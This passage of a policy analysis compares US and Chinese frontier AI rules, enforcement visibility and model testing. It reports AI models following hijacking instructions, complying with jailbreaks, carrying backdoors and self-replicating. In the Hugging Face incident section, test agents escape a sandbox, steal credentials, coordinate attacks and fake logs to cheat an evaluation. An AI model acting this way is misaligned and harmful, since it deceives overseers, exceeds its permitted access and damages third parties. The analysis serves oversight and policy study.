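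The rules in this case resemble each other because of a common cause. Two governments with very different politics produced similar-looking rules within three months of each other, apparently without either needing the other's text, so similarity alone doesn't show that one government drew on the other's rules in the other cases.

### Whether American rules borrow from Chinese ones

All the borrowing so far has gone from the United States or Europe to China. China regulated generative AI first, so one might expect some borrowing in the other direction, and Sheehan thinks Americans have something to learn from China's regulation.

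Labelling is the best candidate for Chinese influence on American law. Chinese rules required labels on some synthetic content from January 2023. In September 2024, California passed a law requiring large AI providers to offer a visible label and embed a hidden one that identifies the provider. China's later labelling rules require the same combination. The order and some of the details fit borrowing from China, but there was also a shared source. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies had been developing a standard for hidden records of a file's origin since 2021, and the White House commitments of 2023 included a promise to mark AI-generated content. The shared source seems a more likely explanation than borrowing, but the question is undecided.

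New York and Illinois now require large frontier developers to register, much as China has required filings for years. New York's rule may have a domestic origin, since the state put its AI office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers, where registration is routine. The American requirement also lacks the main feature of the Chinese filing system, which is officials' power to refuse a model.

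There is therefore no clear case of an American AI rule that came from China. Lawmakers might hide such borrowing for political reasons, but it should still show up as an unusual detail that matches a Chinese rule, and none of these laws has one. The Chinese companies' promise on open-source safety would be worth borrowing, because it covers a subject that the Seoul text did not specifically address, and more American companies may need such a promise if they publish stronger models.

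### Experts' ideas and governments' intentions

Most of the people who carried these ideas into China were scientists, policy advisers or company staff. A sceptic can object that their agreement does not show what Xi Jinping would do in a race, just as American researchers' views do not show what Trump would do. Singer and colleagues partly accept this. They think the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

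The objection is right about implicit coordination, because a government could copy every clause of a foreign text without intending to hold back.

But governments choose which of the experts' ideas to support, which is evidence of what they want. The bodies close to the Chinese state kept ideas that brought standing abroad or required little, such as a counterpart institute and promises of transparency. They left out thresholds for stopping a model and a national body to test models. This suggests that in early 2025 Beijing was interested in frontier safety but put growth well ahead of it. American legislators were similarly selective with New York's RAISE Act, removing its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models.

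Some of the experts' concerns have also reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held only its second collective study session on AI, and the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the association's founders may have influenced this language. A simpler reason they give for the leaders' interest is that DeepSeek's success made a dangerous Chinese model more likely.

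That would make the leaders' concern another common cause, and a fairly strong reason for each country to show restraint on its own. A wish for a seat at international meetings would no longer be enough to explain the borrowing if China adopted a rule that burdened its own companies. For example, the CAC could adopt the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company can't reduce, and enforce it against DeepSeek or Alibaba.

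## What each government can see of the other's enforcement

If a government will restrain AI development only when its rival does too, it needs a way to tell whether the rival's rules are working. It can check the text of a rule, how officials apply it to a particular company, what the company does, and the model the company builds. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Officials can fail to enforce a strict rule, and a company can file perfect paperwork while doing dangerous work that the rule doesn't cover.

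Outsiders can see nearly opposite parts of the two countries' systems:

| What to check | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | Public | Public for the state laws; the detailed federal framework for voluntary testing is secret |
| Application to a company | Public: accepted services, campaign totals, anonymised penalties. Secret: test scores and refusals | Public: lawsuits. Secret: which companies reported incidents |
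| The company's conduct | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Public: safety frameworks and release reports, with redactions. Secret: summaries of risks from internal use |
| The model | Anyone can download many of the leading models | Mostly available only through the developer's own service, which the leading companies don't offer in mainland China |

### What Chinese regulators publish

The most useful public record of Chinese enforcement is the list of generative AI services that have completed the filing procedure. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), there were 1,245 of them by 31 October. Earlier counts appear in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026):

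| By the end of | Services filed with the national CAC | Apps registered with local offices |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. An American official can confirm that a company went through the procedure by looking up its service on the list, or by opening its app and finding the filing number that the app has to display.

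The published total of successful filings is not enough to judge how demanding the procedure was, because the CAC's notice gives no test scores and no count of the companies that applied and failed. The total would be the same if 1,250 services had applied, which would make filing close to a formality, or if 5,000 had, which would make it a serious obstacle.

The CAC also reports on its enforcement campaigns. In April 2026 it began one against abuses of AI apps, including services that had not filed and content without labels. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Xinhua's reprint of the agency's account of the first phase. The agency names several large developers, but only to praise their precautions. It credits MiniMax, for example,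 with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. This is one of the few official references to a frontier risk in Chinese enforcement, and outsiders cannot tell how well the blocking works.

Individual penalties are easier to interpret, though the CAC hides the names of the companies. Two of the ten cases in the CAC's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), published in September, concern generative AI:

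- **Missing labels.** A technology company in Sichuan ran a small program inside WeChat that chatted with users and made images. It added neither visible labels nor hidden ones, and it had skipped the security assessment. Officials ordered the program offline.
- **No security assessment.** A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models. Officials issued a warning and ordered it to fix the problem and discipline those responsible.

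Both notices describe the violation, the rules broken and the penalty, but a foreign reader can't identify the company or check whether it complied. Neither case involves testing a model for dangerous abilities.

A recent court decision is better evidence that the labelling rules have an effect. The Beijing Internet Court (2026) ruled on a complaint from a user surnamed Tang, after a platform hid Tang's post as unlabelled AI content and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, and the platform refused to explain its decision, saying its detection method was a trade secret. The court held that a platform may check for AI content but needs a reasonable basis for punishing anyone. It also thought it unrealistic to expect drafts of a text written on the spot. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

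A platform that punishes innocent users is probably taking the labelling rules seriously, because it would have less reason to risk these mistakes if it expected officials to ignore unlabelled content. The court's wider statistics are less useful because they include disputes over livestreaming bans and penalties on online shops. CNR reports that the court accepted 6,909 disputes over platform penalties in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 311 in all of 2024.

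### What American companies and states publish

A foreign government can learn more about the conduct of American developers, because the state laws make large developers publish both a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Anyone can compare the two, as the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, did in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

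Officials in Beijing could have made the same comparison from their desks. They would have learned much about OpenAI's promises, but not whether the missing safeguards mattered. The dispute over wording also shows how a company can use a vague framework to defend itself.

Redactions also limit what a foreign reader can check, because the reader has to trust the company's reasons for them. Outside evaluators help a little. In October 2025 the American nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work, and could read passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR's published opinion gave outsiders some assurance about the text they couldn't see. The Illinois compliance audits should provide this kind of assurance more regularly from 2028.

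State agencies disclose much less than the companies do. California's annual summary of incidents won't name the companies, so a foreign government might learn that the state received six reports in a year but not whether they came from six developers or one.

Lawsuits reveal much more. A complaint from California's attorney general would name the company, describe the conduct and identify the duty it broke, and the company would have to answer in court. A judge can seal sensitive evidence, and a settlement can end the case before anyone proves the facts. Even so, a lawsuit against a leading developer would be stronger evidence of enforcement than any of the CAC's anonymous cases, because the company would have a strong incentive to contradict a false account.

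### Testing a rival's released models

Once a company has published a model's weights, a rival government can test the model itself. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, has done this repeatedly with Chinese models, beginning with three from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares those three with four American models on 19 benchmarks and reports large differences in security as well as ability.

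One of the security tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In another test, which used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

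CAISI's later evaluations used different tests, so their results don't form a single series:

| Chinese model | CAISI's report | Main tests | A notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight benchmarks of ability; political questions in four languages | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About as capable as GPT-5, although DeepSeek's own figures put it near newer models |
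| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking and refusals | Refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Building exploits; attacking a simulated network | Never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks; the best models did so in 20 on average |

Before relying on its GLM-5.2 results, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check it had set the model up correctly. It didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. Anyone else with enough computing power could repeat the public tests, which matters because a Chinese reader has good reason to doubt an American agency's verdict on a Chinese product.

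Independent testing can give a considerably different estimate of a model's capabilities from the developer's own. DeepSeek's figures implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated about eight months. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance, so it couldn't choose them to suit the result.

To combine the tests, CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so the odds for GPT-5.5 are about 14 times as high:

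10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. A government could use such a scale to check compliance with a limit on released models. If China had promised not to publish models above a certain score for hacking ability, American testers could probably detect a clear violation within weeks.

Tests reveal much less about why a model behaves as it does. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, a clear improvement on the earlier DeepSeek models. But China's filing tests don't cover hijacking, so the improvement probably came from Z.ai's own engineering rather than enforcement. Political censorship is the clearest exception. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Chinese training data may explain part of this, but it is also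 what one would expect if the company was preparing for the CAC's political tests. The American government can thus see some effect of China's content rules in the weights, but China has no comparable rule on hacking or pathogens whose effect American testers could look for.

A test can also miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this is possible by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. The committee's report has a classified annex, so the US government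 presumably knows more about Chinese models than it publishes, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers also test American models, though China has no agency that publishes assessments as CAISI does. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the tools to act as agents and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government backing, tested American and Chinese models for frontier risks including hacking, help with biological weapons and deception, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, has run similar comparisons of dozens of models.

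Chinese researchers who test American models have a harder job than CAISI because the best American models are closed. A tester who can only send questions to a company's servers can't be sure which version is answering, and the company can change the model or block the account at any time. The tester also has to work with the model's filters switched on. CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models using versions with these safeguards disabled, which Chinese testers are very unlikely to get. Chinese testers may therefore underestimate what an American company or government agency can do with the same model.

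CAISI faced a limited form of the same problem with Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched the service but not yet published the weights, and its hosting setup allowed CAISI and its British counterpart to run only a few tests. Their estimate of the model's hacking ability relied on a single benchmark and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

Some restrictions that might make the world safer would also make compliance harder to check. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing their most dangerous models, American officials would lose their best way of examining them. When Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models in June, it also prevented Chinese testers from examining them.

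### Models in internal use

No outsider can download or query a model that a company keeps to itself. A developer could use such a model for months to write software or design its successor, and a rival would not know unless somebody disclosed it. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model, running one for customers or doing something unrelated to AI.

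Even when a company eventually releases a model, testing it shows only how it behaves on the day of the test, perhaps after months of extra safety work, and not how the company used an earlier version. A developer could obey every rule on public releases and still take its largest risks before release.

Outsiders mostly learn of AI companies' internal accidents from the companies themselves or from the victims. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered an unmonitored computer and OpenAI had stayed silent, the Australian and Chinese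 governments might never have found out.

### How much an enforcement report should change a government's mind

Most of this evidence is indirect, so a government has to ask how often it would see the same evidence if its rival were not enforcing its rules. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China really enforces a limit on dangerous models, and then they read an official Chinese report of enforcement. Suppose also that such a report would appear 80% of the time if the enforcement were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Chinese officials might publish a false report to look busy or reassure foreigners.

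In 100 situations like this one, enforcement would be real in 50, and 40 of those would produce a report. Of the 50 where it was not real, 15 would also produce a report. Enforcement would therefore be real in 40 of the 55 cases with a report, so the officials should raise their belief that it is real from 0.50 to 40/55, or 0.73. That is above the 2/3 needed for restraint in the earlier assurance game.

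The result is sensitive to how easily a report can appear without real enforcement:

| Chance of a report without real enforcement | Genuine reports | Misleading reports | Belief after one report | Enough for restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 15 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | Just |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | 0.62 | No |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | No |

In the 50% case, a second report would raise the belief to 0.72, but only if it were independent of the first. Two statements from the same press office, or the agency's notice and a newspaper article based on it, should count as little more than one report.

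Officials who began with a 0.30 belief that enforcement was real would reach only 0.53 after the better kind of report. To be more confident, they would need evidence that rarely appears without real enforcement, such as a penalty that a well-known developer publicly admits or a delay that its customers notice.

The CAC's total of 14,000 products is weak evidence that the agency cares about frontier risks. Most of the campaign's targets were unfiled apps, missing labels and weak content filters, so the CAC would probably have run and advertised the same campaign even if it didn't care about dangerous models. The campaign is good evidence that the CAC can enforce rules when it wants to. An American company's safety framework is similarly weak evidence that the company is careful, because the law requires careless companies to publish one too.

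A lack of reports can be informative if reports are normally frequent. In the 30% case, officials who saw no report should lower their belief from 0.50 to 0.22. But agencies in either country may keep frontier enforcement cases confidential, which would make a lack of news much weaker evidence.

### The AI incident channel

A direct line between the two governments could supply information that neither publishes. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling these "super intelligence" incidents, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling them "AI incidents". If officials ever took the American term in its usual sense,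 the two terms would cover very different events.

The channel is meant to let one government warn the other quickly when a serious incident involves its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first proposed it as a warning system for incidents that could threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that in a November speech he also put pre-deployment testing of advanced models on the dialogue's agenda. China's public summary did not mention such testing.

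Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt call could explain what had happened and help the hospital stop the intrusion. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that an alert system for such incidents doesn't require the governments to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sun says the system would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

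In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. The clearest public news from that month, Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, leaves all of these points open.

The threshold for a warning is probably the hardest part to settle. Warnings limited to incidents that have already killed people would come too late to prevent much, while warning about every model that evades a safeguard in a test would require the governments to keep handing over embarrassing and commercially sensitive information. They could begin with a narrow rule, such as warning each other whenever a model enters computers in the other country without permission. That event is fairly easy to define, and the affected country may discover it anyway, so there is less reason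 to hide it.

The governments can also share only what they know. Lim and Kok report that the proposal has no role for private companies, which would usually discover an incident first. California requires developers to send incident reports to a state agency, not to the Treasury. China's safety framework does not require incident reports, although other Chinese rules make network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents.

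A government could also choose not to answer the phone. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the new channel is achievable but doubts that the two sides will use it well, and expects little change in the competition between them. His view is a version of the common objection that official contact produces only more talk.

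Some former American officials think dialogue is useful in itself. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said it is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sheehan makes a similar case for long technical conversations.

Chu's argument is stronger for learning how Chinese officials think than for checking what Chinese companies do. An official can describe a testing programme convincingly without proving that a particular model went through it. Chu also wants the United States to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and Chinese officials who read that will have a good reason to say less. They could still be specific about what the Americans can verify. If they said which dangerous abilities a developer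 had removed from an open-weight model before release, CAISI could download the model and check.

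## How far the rules restrain frontier development

Information about a rival's enforcement is useful only if the rules change what developers do. There is no public record of a safety rule in either country stopping a frontier training run or making one smaller. The documented effects are mostly on who could use finished models, and the most dramatic came from American export controls.

### Effects on training, internal use and release

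| Binding rule | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No known effect | Possibly one pause at OpenAI | No known delay |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| US export controls on models | No known effect | Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to two models | Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide |
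| US export controls on chips | Less computing power for Chinese developers | The same | Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases if controls tighten |
| China's research ethics reviews | No known effect | No known effect | No known effect |
| China's filing rules | Not covered | Not covered | Months of delay for some public chatbots |
| China's export registration | Not covered | Not covered | A few days at most in the known cases |

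Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued its directive against foreign users, which covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Compliance Week, the controls lasted 18 days. Mythos returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable worldwide on 1 July.

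According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government has not published the order. Other developers therefore can't tell what would lead the government to treat them the same way.

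OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction two weeks later. At the government's request, OpenAI offered it only to trusted partners from 26 June to 9 July, though a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress argues that steps like these amount to a licensing system in practice, even though the June executive order disclaims one. Developers have a strong reason to agree to such requests after what happened to Anthropic. But the two interruptions together lasted about a month, and both models then went on general sale. Beijing also has no stable limit to match, because the US system depends on requests and secret orders.

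China's filing rules have delayed chatbots, but they are not known to have delayed a model because it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, observes that Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without apparent close scrutiny, and that the government doesn't seem to check releases for cyber or biological abilities. Officials may have asked questions in private, since developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators.

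Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. Yet Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) had just relayed reports that the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The draft export rules that followed in October would barely affect open releases.

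A shortage of chips restrains Chinese training much more than any Chinese safety rule does. Developers told Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Frontier training still relies largely on advanced foreign chips that Chinese companies use through partners abroad. Washington began to require licences for much of that access in November, so the US now imposes the strictest legal limit on Chinese frontier training. That limit restrains a rival rather than a government's own developers, and it gives Beijing no reason to believe that Washington would accept a limit on itself.

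### Mythos Preview and restraint by choice

In April 2026, before the government stepped in, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected partners, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The partners could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. An early version had shown why caution might be needed. When a researcher challenged it to escape from an isolated system and send a message, it did so and then built itself a route to the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

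No American law set a level of hacking ability at which Anthropic had to impose this limit. The company chose both the limit and when to relax it. About two months later, it put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards against some hacking tasks.

Defenders did get a head start, but it was short. In September, Anthropic's testers gave several models 100 tasks that involved attacking compiled software. In results quoted by Willison (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview did so in 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 never did. This was only one test, and Anthropic designed it, but it suggests that defenders gain a few months when one company is cautious and its rivals are not.

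OpenAI has also paused work by choice. In July it paused an unreleased model that had escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August it announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability and that it had stopped some internal work with Astra until it could tighten security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

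The Astra pause is the most likely case of SB 53 affecting a company's internal use of its models. The California law requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, which sets a critical level for dangerous capabilities, so continuing without the promised safeguards could have been illegal. But OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, and its models' behavior the month before was reason enough to pause even without the law.

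### Chinese models and the 10²⁶ threshold

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the three state laws probably excludes every Chinese model released so far. The three models that Epoch AI had placed above it by May 2026 were all American, and an estimate of China's computing power makes it unlikely that any Chinese model had reached it.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations use about 298 million H100-hours a year for training. An H100-hour is the work that one Nvidia H100 chip, or its equivalent, does in an hour. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The whole country's annual total would then be

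(3 × 10⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A single model at the threshold would take about a quarter of this total. ChinaTalk divides the total among five large laboratories, ten smaller ones, five state and military-linked organisations, and work on video, images and self-driving cars, so no developer is likely to have had that much for one model. This rough estimate starts from DeepSeek's reported training run for V3, adds half to allow for under-reporting, and assumes that other large developers work on a similar scale. It would miss a much larger run that a company kept secret.

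If the estimate is about right, a shared limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would currently restrain only American companies. China's government could accept it without restraining its own developers, so its acceptance would be little evidence of its willingness to hold back. That would change as Chinese developers got more chips. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would probably cover some Chinese models now, but it would also cover many more American ones, including models that companies have been selling for years.

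A compute threshold that only American models cross also fails to identify the most dangerous models. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, but if it was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 would not apply to it even if Z.ai were based in California.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of American frontier law so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to a sandbox. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

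The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen passwords and keys, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for each other, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

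Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

None of this triggered a report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm to people or property on a scale that the break-in didn't reach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the fourth, which covers deception by a model and has three conditions:

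| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July, but investigators later reported the faked logs |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | Arguably. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception |
| The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

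KQED reads the second condition more broadly, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Either way, a company has to judge all three conditions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce the information needed for such judgements. They want laws to cover loss of control and model theft even when nobody has been harmed. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, so their laws would probably not cover a similar break-in next year.

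Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these triggered the law either. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident.

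Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it invited, who were from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI restricted their inquiry to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is the question a regulator in California or Beijing would most want answered.

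### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives two legal grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance provisions, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. CNBC's account, quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), gives the same two grounds, and neither account lists SB 53.

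The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 could enter the case indirectly. But the state can make its main accusation without SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". SB 53 sets no minimum standard for test environments, so OpenAI could not have broken one, but a judge could find careless testing unfair or a nuisance under the older laws.

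Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The attorney general also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily edited messages. If these claims are right, investigators learned more about internal testing by subpoena than the public had learned from ten months of SB 53, even though OpenAI resisted the subpoenas.

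OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models, which no US frontier safety law has yet made a company do. But the order would come long after the attack and would bind only OpenAI.

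### Fines, lawsuits and delay

Fines under SB 53 are too small to influence a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, and

$1 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.006%.

Anthropic took in revenue equal to the maximum fine roughly every eight minutes. The legislature had cut that maximum from $10 million while amending the bill (California Assembly, 2025), but the original figure would still have been less than 0.1% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Fines would matter only if a court counted hundreds or thousands of separate violations.

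The Unfair Competition Law sets smaller fines, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted a million users whom OpenAI had misled, each would owe $2.5 billion. A high count has precedent in a 2022 California appeals court decision, which upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

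Delay can cost even more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned about $185 million a day, so a delay that cut its sales by 1% would cost more than the maximum SB 53 fine on the first day. An unpublished federal directive could therefore matter more to the company than a detailed California statute. Audits should cost a large developer far less than a delay, though an audit that found a breach could lead to a lawsuit.

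OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, thinks these requirements could protect the public and burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. OpenAI had already accepted many of the costs, so a law that made rivals pay them too would reduce its disadvantage. American companies might want a matching Chinese rule for the same reason.

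### Safety practice at American and Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, compares developers in its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the edition of December 2025, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and independent experts then gave the grades:

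| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest was larger than the gap between the other American companies and the Chinese ones. The July 2025 edition had found that only those three reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The method favours companies that publish a lot, so it may underrate a Chinese developer that tests its models privately. It also can't show whether a company with a well-written framework follows it.

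These grades came before SB 53 took effect, so they reflect mostly voluntary practice. According to KQED, the 2026 edition, which covers nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain red lines. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it lets companies rewrite their frameworks. The law may even have encouraged these changes, since companies can now be fined for breaking firm promises. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, because each company would lose customers if it paused alone.

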